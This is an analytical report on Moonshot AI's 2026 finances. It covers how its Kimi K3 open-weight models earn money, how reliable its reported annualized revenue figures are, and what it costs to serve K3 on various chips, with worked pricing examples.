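# Moonshot AI's revenue, Kimi K3 and the losses of open-weight model businesses in 2026

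## What Moonshot AI is and how an open-weight lab earns and spends money

Moonshot AI is a Chinese AI company based in Beijing. It develops Kimi, a series of large language models (programs that generate text and computer code), and sells access to them. Since July 2025 it has also let anyone download its main models. The newest generation, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026 and quickly attracted many customers and investors. Annualized revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion in August, and by October investors had valued the company at about $50 billion. Two Chinese rivals, Z.ai and MiniMax, each lost more than three times their revenue in 2025, according to figures in The Next Web's *Moonshot is chasing a $50bn valuation*. Does Moonshot's revenue support its valuation, given what it costs to build a model and then give it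 away?

### From a chatbot to models for developers

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded Moonshot in March 2023. Yang, the chief executive, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google and Meta. He named the company after his favourite album, Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Moonshot is still small, with about 300 people. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists among its backers the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan and the venture capital firm HSG, formerly Sequoia China. The Next Web also lists state-linked funds.

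Moonshot's first product was Kimi, a consumer chatbot released in October 2023 that could take in 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. In March 2024 the company announced a tenfold increase in that limit, and so many people used Kimi that the service went down for two days. By May it was selling priority access through six paid plans. The cheapest cost 5.2 yuan and lasted four days, while the most expensive cost 399 yuan and lasted a year. Kimi fell from third in monthly active users in August 2024 to seventh in June 2025, according to the tracking site aicpb.com.

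In July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, a model that anyone could download. It was built for programming and for agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Chen's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* linked the release to a trend among AI companies of publishing their models in the hope of wider adoption, and to Moonshot's rivalry with DeepSeek, another Chinese lab. Moonshot followed K2 with K2 Thinking in November 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April. It released Kimi Code, an assistant that writes software from a programmer's command line, alongside K2.5.

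American companies began using these models, and Gordon gives three examples. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 model. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to K2.6. The AI start-up Thinking Machines used K2.5 to generate early training data for a model called Inkling. Moonshot's typical customers were shifting from people who chat to programmers and companies whose software sends requests all day.

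### Weights, tokens and what "open-weight" allows

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them. In training, the developer uses thousands of specialised chips to run huge quantities of text through the model, gradually adjusting the weights until the model predicts text well. A second stage, post-training, gives the model tasks such as repairing software and reinforces whatever led to a good result. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference.

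Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. Every token takes computation, so token counts are a natural basis for measuring and pricing use. A lab pays to train a model before the model earns anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many customers later use it. The cost of inference, which is running the trained model, comes afterwards and rises with use.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Lv (2026) explained in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that users can modify K3, train it further on their own data and run it on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American labs, keep the weights of their flagship models private and sell only access. Press reports often call open-weight models open-source, although the weights don't include the training data or the full recipe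 for training.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* page describes the licence that comes with K3's weights as allowing commercial use "with restrictions". 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, calculated that the weights of K3's successor take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, which is too much for practically any single consumer machine. Most people who want to use a free model of this size therefore pay either Moonshot or a third-party host, a company that runs the model and sells access but had no part in making it.

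### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China) and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion in the K2 series, which made it the largest open-weight model at the time. It uses only about 104 billion of them, under 4 percent, to process each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes inference much cheaper than the total size would suggest. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, placed K3 third on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored 57 points, 13 more than K2.6, while the next-highest open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. Moonshot priced K3 accordingly, charging well over three times as much for its output as for K2.6's.

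Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. According to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is K3 with much more post-training, so it is the same size. It entered the index in fourth place with 55 points, 11 more than K3, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). K3's own score had dropped to 44 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests since July. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly relative to frontier models before.

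Four days later, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index so that 60 percent of it comes from private test sets or held-out answers. K3.1 Pro fell to 46 points, 12 behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, compared with a gap of 3 on the previous version. The new version also gives more weight to scientific research, where K3.1 Pro did poorly, so it is hard to know how much of the change comes from keeping the questions private. But a developer cannot easily train a model for questions it has never seen, so the later figure is probably the better guide to what a customer gets. Among models whose weights were already public that day, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, which means K3 had held its lead for about three months at most.

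In the latest standings, from 3 December, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, against 368 for the overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes these scores from a second Artificial Analysis scale, one designed for comparisons over time, and measures how long ago a publicly sold proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. An earlier Claude model had reached K3.1 Pro's score 93 days before. That lag was 64 days when the K3.1 Pro weights were released, and 95 days when K3 was released. 问舟 found that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 sessions of real use.

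### Where the money comes from and where it goes

An open-weight lab such as Moonshot AI has three sources of income. The oldest is subscriptions, the regular fees that individuals and businesses pay for the Kimi app, Kimi Code and related office tools. The fee is largely fixed however much a subscriber uses the service, so a programmer who runs a coding agent all day can use more inference than the fee covers, while a subscriber who asks two questions a week costs almost nothing to serve.

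Developers mostly pay through the API, which lets their software send requests to a model. They pay by the token, so revenue and inference costs rise together. How good this business is depends on the difference between the price of a token and the cost of producing it.

Moonshot's third source of revenue is a share of what other companies make by hosting K3, which they can do only because the weights are public. Such hosts can be very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the traffic of one American host, Fireworks AI, at more than 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Under an unrestricted licence, hosts would not have to pay the models' developers any of the money from that traffic. The Next Web describes this as a structural problem, in which other firms run the model and collect the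 fees. K3's licence therefore requires a host that makes more than $20 million a year from selling access to sign an agreement and pay Moonshot a revenue share of up to 30 percent. The host pays for the chips, so Moonshot has hardly any inference costs on this income.

Inference costs are the costs of running the models for users, which include chips, owned or rented, and the electricity and data centres they need. Computing capacity also limits how many users Moonshot can serve. Within days of K3's launch, the company had to stop accepting new sign-ups because it was short of computing power. Training and research costs cover the big training runs, the many smaller experiments before them (including those that fail), data and researchers' pay. The rest of the spending goes on other staff and marketing. With 300 people, Moonshot's payroll may be small by industry standards, but advertising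 a consumer app could still be expensive.

### How revenue and losses can grow together

The figures below are invented and describe no real company. They show an open-weight lab in two successive years, in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Subscriptions | 50 | 130 |
| API use | 45 | 240 |
| Payments from third-party hosts | 5 | 30 |
| **Revenue** | **100** | **400** |
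| Inference | −60 | −220 |
| **Gross profit** | **40** | **180** |
| Training and research | −150 | −400 |
| Other staff and marketing | −40 | −90 |
| **Result for the year** | **−150** | **−310** |

Revenue quadruples, and the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service, rises from 40 to 45 percent. The loss still doubles, because the lab spends an extra $250 million on its next model while gross profit rises by only $140 million.

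An investor might accept that. Suppose revenue reaches $1 billion in Year 3 with a gross margin of 50 percent, and the lab holds its other spending steady. It then makes $10 million, because its gross profit is $500 million and its other costs are $490 million. But if it doubles its training budget to $800 million to keep up with competitors, it loses $390 million on the same revenue. Profitability therefore depends largely on whether a lab can ever stop raising its training budget, and Raschka's measurements suggest why that is difficult. K3.1 Pro did not get any worse between 4 November and 3 December, but its lag behind the frontier grew by 29 days.

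A lab can also lose money because serving customers costs more than they pay, which is a worse problem. If inference had cost the lab $480 million in Year 2 instead of $220 million, it would have lost $80 million on serving customers before paying for any research, and $570 million in all. Growth would then deepen the loss, and even cutting the whole research budget would not eliminate it. Two labs with the same revenue and growth can differ in this way, so judging a lab's position requires knowing its inference costs.

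Companies and newspapers most often quote annualized revenue, which reflects none of this. If the invented lab took in $60 million in December of Year 2, its annualized revenue would be twelve times that, $720 million. Its accounts for the same year would show a loss of $310 million on recognized revenue (the amount booked for the period) of $400 million.

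## Reading the revenue figure: from $100 million to $1 billion a year

Moonshot AI has not published any accounts. Outsiders know about its 2026 sales only from a few unaudited figures that unnamed people gave to reporters. According to those figures, annualized revenue was above $100 million in early March, $200 million in April, $300 million in June and above $1 billion in August. The company is aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year.

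### Where the figures come from

The March figure comes from Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet that cited people familiar with the matter. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million about a month after the company released K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, which relayed the story on 30 March.

Bloomberg reported both the April and the June figures. A reprint of its story, *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), explains that its sources for June wanted to stay anonymous because they were discussing a private deal. Chinese newspapers had already printed the same number on 30 June. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) traced it to someone at an institution close to Moonshot, who said that the company had disclosed it in funding talks and that it dated from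 mid-June. Reports differ slightly on when Moonshot reached $200 million. A Shanghai Securities News item in 华尔街见闻's *ARR破3亿美元 月之暗面估值增至315亿美元* puts it in May.

The August figure and the year-end target of $2 billion also come from Bloomberg. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) summarised the Bloomberg story on 12 September. People familiar with the matter said Moonshot had recently told investors that its annualized revenue passed $1 billion in August, and some said the company expected the pace of sales to double again.

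No later figure has come out. The research firm Sacra's company profile, *Moonshot AI*, covers events up to mid-November and still gives $1 billion as the current figure. A prospectus would settle most of the doubts because it has to contain audited accounts. But according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), Moonshot reportedly applied for its Hong Kong listing confidentially, so the document is not public. In early September, 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* reported that Moonshot, when asked about the application, said it did not comment on market rumours and had nothing to disclose for now.

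The March, June and August figures all came out while Moonshot was raising money, and whoever passed them on may well have wanted the round to succeed. Several newspapers may have relied on the same investor presentation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But investors who put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company normally get to see its books, and a founder preparing a stock-market listing has a lot to lose by misleading them. The numbers are therefore unlikely to be invented and much more likely to be real figures calculated in a flattering way, which the measure Moonshot uses makes easy to do.

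### The two meanings of ARR

Most of these reports use the abbreviation ARR, which 晚点LatePost explains can stand for two things. *Annual recurring revenue*, a term from companies that sell software by subscription, traditionally counts only subscription income. That income stays about the same from month to month, so a company that knows how many customers renew or upgrade can forecast next year's sales fairly well. *Annual run rate* is annualized revenue, which can include API use and even custom projects that a customer will never order again.

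Moonshot does not seem to have said whether the $300 million counts only subscriptions or is a run rate that includes API sales. It is almost certainly a run rate. The API brought in more than 70 percent of revenue in June, so subscriptions made up less than 30 percent. If subscriptions alone had come to $300 million a year, Moonshot's total sales would already have been running above $1 billion a year, and nobody reported anything like that until after K3.

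A run rate is a good guide to the coming year's revenue if sales hardly change, which is often nearly true of subscription software. 钛媒体's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* lists three conditions for using ARR to value a company: customers keep renewing, switching to another supplier is costly, and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Companies that sell metered API access struggle to meet all three. A customer can connect its software to several models and send more work to whichever is better or cheaper, without waiting for a contract to run out. The lab's inference costs also rise with use.

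Suppose a company uses Kimi to rewrite a large body of old software. It buys $500,000 worth of tokens in August and, with the work finished, $50,000 worth in September. Multiplying each month's spending by twelve gives annualized revenue of $6 million for August and $600,000 for September. A $50,000 monthly subscription would give $600,000 in both months. Not all API income is this erratic. According to Jiemian's report, some business customers had made spending commitments and prepayment guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority access to Moonshot's computing capacity.

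When sales are growing quickly, annualized revenue also depends on which period a company scales up to a year. Z.ai's figure for August was about $1.6 billion based on the whole month (multiplied by 12) and more than $2 billion based on the last week (multiplied by 52), according to 钛媒体. Moonshot's $1 billion might rest on either method. If it comes from the whole month, Moonshot's August sales were about $83 million. If it comes from a single week, that week's sales were about $19 million, and with growth like Z.ai's the whole month's would have been only about $67 million. 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* notes that the Financial Times raised the same problem on 27 August. Usage-based sales fluctuate, and companies choose different periods, so their figures are hard to compare.

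### What Moonshot probably booked

Annualized revenue of $300 million means sales of $25 million a month. Moonshot only reached that pace in mid-June 2026, and in early March it was selling a third as much, so it took in less than $150 million in the first half of the year.

The table below gives a rough estimate of recognized revenue, in millions of dollars, based on the dated figures. The estimate assumes that annualized revenue started the year at zero, rose in a straight line to each reported figure in turn (with dates taken as 5 March, 15 April and 15 June), and kept rising at the last rate until the end of June.

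| Period | Days | Average annualized revenue | Revenue in the period |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 January to 4 March | 63 | 50 | 8.6 |
| 5 March to 14 April | 41 | 150 | 16.8 |
| 15 April to 14 June | 61 | 250 | 41.8 |
| 15 to 30 June | 16 | 313 | 13.7 |
| **First half of 2026** | **181** | | **80.9** |

That comes to about $81 million, a little over half of $150 million. Changing the assumptions does not change the estimate much. It falls to about $73 million if Moonshot reached $200 million in mid-May, and rises to about $90 million if the company was already selling at a rate of $100 million a year on 1 January.

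Revenue at the beginning of the year is the hardest to pin down, partly because of a claim from February. TechNode (2026), citing sources familiar with the matter, reported that K2.5 had brought in more revenue in 20 days than Moonshot earned in all of 2025. But even at a rate of $100 million a year, which Moonshot had not yet reached, 20 days of sales come to about $5.5 million. Revenue for the whole of 2025 would have been lower still, which is surprisingly little for a company whose chatbot had millions of users and had offered paid plans since 2024. The total could be that low because Moonshot only began charging for K2 in October 2025, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. Alternatively, the sources may have been counting money received, including prepayments, which a company books as revenue only as it delivers the service.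 The two totals can be far apart in a month when many customers pay in advance.

The same method gives a range for Moonshot's 2026 revenue, assuming sales jumped to the August level of $1 billion a year as soon as K3 came out on 17 July. If sales stayed at that level for the rest of the year, Moonshot would book about $560 million. If they rose steadily from the start of September and reached the target of $2 billion a year on 31 December, it would book about $720 million. So even if Moonshot hits its target, its revenue for the year will probably be little more than a third of the $2 billion in the headlines.

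### Growth before and after K3

K3 often gets the credit for sales that Moonshot made before releasing it. Curry (2026) makes this mistake in the headline *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M*. Moonshot reached $300 million in ARR with K2.5 and K2.6 in mid-June, a month before K3 came out. 李's report attributed the growth to new model versions, which had led developers to use the API more. Moonshot was also preparing its stock-market listing before the launch, according to the Bloomberg story.

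K3 can account for growth only after mid-July, when growth was much faster. Annualized revenue rose by about $200 million between early March and mid-June, then by at least $700 million by August. It is less clear how much use of Moonshot's models grew. Revenue in August was about 3.3 times June's, and K3's output costs well over three times as much as K2.6's. If all API customers had moved to K3 and kept buying the same number of tokens, their spending could have risen by about that much. Many probably stayed on cheaper models, and the launch certainly brought in new customers, so use must have grown too. Without figures for tokens sold, outsiders cannot separate the effect of price from the effect of demand.

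### Did daily sales rise sixfold?

Reports after the launch described even faster growth. On 21 July, Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot's daily revenue had risen at least sixfold since K3 went live. Three days earlier, Moonshot's president, Zhang Yutong, wrote on social media, without giving an amount, that ARR from business customers had multiplied and had its largest one-day increase ever, according to 晚点LatePost.

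In June Moonshot's sales were about $820,000 a day. Six times that is $4.9 million a day, or $1.8 billion a year. The August figure of $1 billion a year is about $2.7 million a day, which is much more than in June but only a little over half of what the sixfold claim implies. The year-end target is further evidence that the jump did not last. At $1.8 billion, Moonshot would have been within $200 million of its goal in the first week, and would have been unlikely to tell investors in September that sales had to double to reach $2 billion.

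Some of the gap probably comes from the launch itself. Developers try a new model on many tasks, then keep using it only where it is worth the price. Subscriptions can also inflate a daily figure. The most expensive monthly plan that Sacra lists costs $199. The customer pays this on the first day, but Moonshot earns it over the month, at about $6.60 a day. A rush of new subscribers would therefore raise daily takings far more than annualized revenue. That rush ended quickly, because Moonshot paused new subscriptions on 19 July.

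Subscriptions are unlikely to explain the whole increase. If API sales had tripled from their June level, subscriptions and other income would have had to bring in about $3.2 million a day for the total to rise sixfold. That would require more than 80,000 people to sign up for the $39 plan every day. A temporary surge in API use probably played a large part as well.

From late July, customers could also buy K3 from third-party hosts. 钛媒体's article on Moonshot's fundraising names two American ones, Together AI and DigitalOcean. Customers' payments to third-party hosts did not count as Moonshot's revenue, except for any share the hosts paid to Moonshot.

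The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Neither Quartz nor The Next Web, which repeated the claim, gives the level of daily sales before the rise. If customers had been putting off purchases in expectation of a new model, sales just before the launch may have been lower than in June. August's true figure could also be somewhat higher, since it was given only as "above $1 billion". Still, the August figure is the better guide to Moonshot's size because it refers to a time several weeks after the launch, whereas the sixfold claim covers four or five days at most.

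### Who pays Moonshot

*在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李信马, 2026) reports that API sales made up more than 70 percent of revenue by June and that their share was still rising. It attributes this to Huang Zhenxin, the head of Moonshot's business with companies, who was speaking at an Amazon Web Services conference in China. Few of the other financial details come from a named executive. On annualized revenue of $300 million, that share is at least $210 million from the API, which leaves less than $90 million from subscriptions and everything else. Huang also said that API revenue and the number of paying users overseas had each grown by 400 percent, but neither article says since when, so these growth rates are of little use.

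DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) repeated the API share a few days after K3 launched, but the number is older. The split may have changed since then, and it is hard to guess in which direction. K3's higher price would have increased API revenue, but Bloomberg's sources said consumers and businesses were also increasingly interested in Kimi subscriptions. Third-party hosts probably contributed very little to the August total. In late August, Moonshot was still negotiating revenue shares with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Yang described cloud providers as a possible new source of income.

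More than half of Moonshot's revenue comes from outside China. According to KrASIA, the company told investors that overseas sales had overtaken domestic sales within days of K2.5's release, and that the number of paying users worldwide had grown fourfold. Late last year, before that release, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wrote in an internal letter that overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November. None of these reports gives the exact split between overseas and domestic revenue. Sacra adds that more than 70 percent of new users after K3's launch came from outside China, but many of them may pay nothing. That figure is unrelated to the 70 percent of revenue that comes from the API.

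Over roughly the same period, the Kimi chatbot's monthly users fell 58 percent, from 21.65 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 9.03 million in the fourth, according to 虎嗅's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026). (The article mistakenly describes this as a single quarter's fall.) 虎嗅 blames Moonshot's decision to stop spending more than 700 million yuan (about $100 million) a year on attracting users, while Sacra links the fall to the rise of DeepSeek. Both explanations are probably right. According to 钛媒体's article on Moonshot's fundraising, the company cut its advertising sharply after DeepSeek's R1 model began to draw users away in early 2025.

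Losing these users does not seem to have cost Moonshot much revenue. By March 2026, its sales were growing quickly with a much smaller chatbot audience, and its annualized revenue was about what it had spent each year on the advertising. Kimi's monthly user count is therefore a poor guide to how the business is doing.

虎嗅 argues that the developers and businesses now paying Moonshot are riskier customers than consumers, because they watch prices closely and will leave as soon as a rival offers better value. They can also be large enough that losing one would hurt. In March, when annualized revenue had just passed $100 million, a customer spending $20 million a year would have accounted for almost a fifth of it.

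## What it costs to serve Kimi K3 and what Moonshot charges

K3 brings in more money per token than Moonshot's earlier models but takes more hardware to run. The margin after hardware costs depends on which chips Moonshot uses, what kind of work customers send and how busy they keep the chips. Moonshot has published K3's design and prices, and chip makers and researchers have measured how fast it runs. Those figures show roughly when revenue from K3 covers the cost of serving it, but not how much Moonshot earns from it.

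### Why K3 needs so much memory

K3 passes each token through 93 layers. In 92 of them, nearly all the parameters sit in 896 blocks called experts. A small component called the router picks 16 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token, according to Moonshot's model card for K3 (2026).

Based on the dimensions on the card, each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The 896 experts in each of 92 layers add up to 2.72 trillion parameters, about 97 percent of the model. The 16 that the router picks in each layer add up to only 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so active parameters are in parts that process every token, such as the shared experts and the attention layers, which relate a token to the text before it.

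The computation needed for each token depends on the number of active parameters. Each one is used in about two arithmetic operations, so K3 needs roughly 208 billion operations per token, compared with 5.6 trillion if it used all its parameters. Memory requirements depend on the size of the whole model. The router may pick any of the 896 experts for the next token, and fetching them from slower storage would take far too long, so they all have to be in the chips' memory. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, therefore advises customers to choose a cluster large enough for the full model but to expect a speed based on its active parameters.

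Keeping all the experts loaded is less wasteful when many people use the model at once, because different tokens go to different experts. If the router spread its choices evenly, a batch of 128 tokens would use about 90 percent of the experts in each layer. A chip also has to read an expert's weights from memory only once per batch to apply them to every token that needs them. With only a few users, Moonshot would pay for the same memory but spread the cost over far fewer tokens.

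Moonshot reduced the memory requirement by storing most weights in 4 bits each instead of the more usual 16. It used the rounded weights during post-training so that K3 would learn to work with them. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, but Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the published files total 1.56 terabytes. SemiAnalysis's *Inference Dashboard* page on K3 explains most of the difference: the attention layers, the shared experts and a few other parts are not stored at 4 bits, and each group of 32 compressed weights needs an extra number to set its scale.

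### How many chips that takes

The smallest practical setup for running K3 is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM is an open-source program for running language models, and its developers worked with Moonshot's design before the weights were released. They found that K3 could "barely fit" on eight B300s. It needs at least 16 of Nvidia's slightly older B200 or GB200 chips. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide uses 32 H200 chips, which are from the generation before that.

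In its launch post, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), Moonshot recommends much larger clusters, with 64 or more chips joined by very fast connections. K3 runs on fewer chips, but less efficiently. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip more memory for customers' text and lets it process larger batches. But the chips have to exchange data in every layer, so slow connections would cancel out the benefit.

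Customers' text needs memory because each layer of a standard model stores a record of every earlier token, so the memory needed grows with the text. Only 24 of K3's layers work this way. The other 69 use a method that Moonshot calls Kimi Delta Attention, which compresses all the earlier text into a record of fixed size. According to vLLM, one such record takes as much memory as a few thousand tokens do in an ordinary K3 layer. The fixed size is the main reason Moonshot can offer a limit of a million tokens per request.

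### The price list and the discount for repeated text

Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $15 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Input that the system has recently processed and saved costs $0.30 per million tokens. The Decoder compared these prices with those of K2.6, which cost $0.95 for input, $4 for output and $0.16 for saved input. K3's output costs 3.75 times as much as K2.6's, but its saved input costs less than twice as much.

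Output costs more because it is slower to produce. K3 can process thousands of input tokens in parallel because the whole text is available at the start, but it has to generate output step by step because each new token depends on those before it. Operators can speed this up with a small second model that guesses the next few tokens, which K3 then checks all at once. In vLLM's tests on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The method works best on predictable text, and K3 produced about 4.7 tokens per step in programming, compared with 2.6 in creative writing.

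The discount on saved, or cached, input matters most for coding agents. An agent working on a program might read a file, change a line, run a test and read the error message. Each step is a new request, and the agent resends the whole conversation each time, including its instructions and every file it has read. Caching lets the chips load saved records of the earlier text and process only what is new, instead of processing everything again. The saved text has to match from the first token onwards, so a change near the beginning makes everything after it count as new. Moonshot says in its launch post that more than 90 percent of the input for programming work on its own API comes from the cache.

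K3's compressed records make caching harder. Each new token overwrites them, so the system has to save copies along the way. Saving one for every token would quickly fill the memory, so vLLM always saves a copy at the end of a prompt and can also save them at intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. If a new request matched the first 60,000 tokens of an earlier one but the last usable copy was at 32,000, the chips would have to process the other 28,000 again. To avoid this when many requests share an opening, vLLM saves an extra copy the second time the same opening appears.

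Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (late July 2026) lists only these three prices. Moonshot has since added a separate charge for saving text to the cache, and it plans to withdraw the cheaper K2.6 and K2.7 Code at the end of December, according to TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models*. In China, K3.1 Pro costs about a third less than K3, at 13 yuan instead of 20 per million input tokens and 68 yuan instead of 100 per million output tokens, according to TMTPost (钛媒体)'s *Kimi 半年三次道歉* (2026).

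### The price of one request

Suppose a coding agent sends K3 100,000 tokens of input, 90 percent of which is in the cache, and gets 5,000 tokens back. At launch prices, the request costs about 13 cents.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cached input | 90,000 | $0.30 | $0.027 |
| New input | 10,000 | $3.00 | $0.030 |
| Output | 5,000 | $15.00 | $0.075 |
| **Total** | **105,000** | | **$0.132** |

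Without caching, the same request would cost 37.5 cents. On K2.6 it would cost 4.4 cents, about a third of K3's price.

In this example output makes up more than half of the bill, but real agents tend to write much less. SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026) used recordings of the firm's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, because most steps are short commands, such as opening a file. Up to 95 percent of the input could come from the cache. At K3's prices, a request like that costs 6.8 cents, including about four cents for cached input and less than one for output. The median session had 65 requests, which would cost about $4.45 in total.

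Moonshot's income from coding agents therefore depends much more on the $0.30 price for cached text than on the $15 output price. Loading cached text takes little computation, but it still costs Moonshot money because the text occupies memory and K3's 24 ordinary attention layers have to reread it for every token the model generates.

### When sales cover the rent

The smallest cluster that Moonshot recommends has 64 chips. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, including power, the cluster costs $128 an hour. At a price of $15 per million, Moonshot would have to sell about 8.5 million output tokens an hour, or 2,400 a second, to cover that.

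That leaves out what customers pay for input. Including it lowers the number of output tokens needed. The table shows the effect for three kinds of request: the 13-cent example, the one Nvidia uses to test K3 (64,000 tokens of input, 90 percent of it cached, and 400 of output), and the median request in SemiAnalysis's recordings.

| Type of request | Sales per million output tokens | Output per second to cover $128 an hour | Per chip |
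|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Output only | $15 | 2,370 | 37 |
| The 13-cent example | $26 | 1,350 | 21 |
| Nvidia's test | $106 | 335 | 5.2 |
| SemiAnalysis's median request | $154 | 230 | 3.6 |

The lower targets may be no easier to reach, because SemiAnalysis's median request has 320 input tokens for every output token, so the chips also produce far fewer output tokens per hour. Nvidia's guide gives the speeds of real chips on the same kind of request, which a fair comparison needs. Multiplying those speeds by K3's launch prices gives the most Moonshot could pay for an hour of each chip without losing money.

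| Nvidia chip | Output tokens per second, per chip | Sales per chip-hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| H200 | 3.5 | $1.35 |
| GB200 | 20 to 33 | $7.70 to $12.60 |
| GB300 | 50 to 91 | $19.20 to $34.90 |

On an H200 at $2 an hour, Moonshot would lose money on K3 even if the chip ran constantly. On a GB200 at the same price, it would bring in about four to six times the rent. The newest chips surely cost more than $2 an hour, but they are so much faster that they would probably still be cheaper for serving K3.

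These results come with several qualifications. Nvidia sells the chips and wants the new ones to look good. Its faster results assume a success rate for the small guessing model instead of measuring it, while the H200 test didn't use a guessing model. The H200 test also had 32 chips serving only four requests at a time, at about 40 tokens a second each. A provider that accepted slower answers could serve more customers on the same chips. Moonshot runs K3 on its own software and has a strong incentive to tune it for the chips it has.

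Those chips may well be older ones. The notes to the launch post say that Moonshot ran some of its tests on the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules and which is weaker than the related H200. The post also describes how Moonshot had K3 optimise code for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes both chips, and for another manufacturer's chips. This doesn't prove that Moonshot serves customers on H20s, but it is a reason not to assume that the profitable results in the table apply to Moonshot.

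### Idle chips and long conversations

All these calculations assume that the chips are always busy. Rent is due even when they are idle, and if they have work for only half the day, sales per chip-hour fall by half. The lower GB200 figure would drop from $7.70 to about $3.85. More than half of Moonshot's revenue comes from abroad, which helps because its customers' working days don't all overlap. Moonshot can also use spare chips for research. But it needs enough capacity for the busiest hours, and some of that will be idle at other times.

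Long conversations reduce the number of customers a chip can serve at once. According to SemiAnalysis, a machine with eight B300s has memory for only about 3.25 million tokens of customers' text once the model's weights are loaded. When SemiAnalysis replayed its recorded sessions, output rose until eight were running at once. With more than eight, the memory filled up, the system began discarding saved text that it would soon need again, and the share of input coming from the cache fell below 10 percent. For the median request, that means processing about 128,000 tokens from scratch instead of 7,000.

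A lower cache rate brings in more money per request but also creates more work. If only half of the input in the 13-cent example came from the cache, the customer would pay 24 cents, or 82 percent more, and the chips would have five times as much new input to process. Whether Moonshot gains or loses depends on how much it costs to process that input. SemiAnalysis points out that K3's ordinary attention layers save work when the model writes but add work when it reads. That tradeoff made sense for models that write long answers, but models running agents mostly read. SemiAnalysis expects Moonshot to drop the method in its next generation of models.

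Price cuts also raise the amount Moonshot has to sell. If the dollar price of output fell by 32 percent, as the yuan price did with K3.1 Pro, it would be $10.20 per million tokens. The 64 chips would then have to generate about 3,500 tokens a second, instead of 2,400, for output sales alone to cover the chips' rent.

### Why heavy subscribers can cost more than they pay

Subscribers pay a flat fee instead of these token prices. In late July, Moonshot's paid international plans cost $19, $39, $99 and $199 a month, with a discount for paying yearly. More expensive plans give larger allowances and let a user run more agents at once, each sending its own requests. The top two plans allow up to eight agents.

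At API prices, $19 would pay for about four median coding sessions from SemiAnalysis's recordings. A programmer who ran one such session every working day would use about $98 worth of K3 a month. If serving K3 cost Moonshot half the API price, it would spend $49 a month on a customer who might be paying $19.

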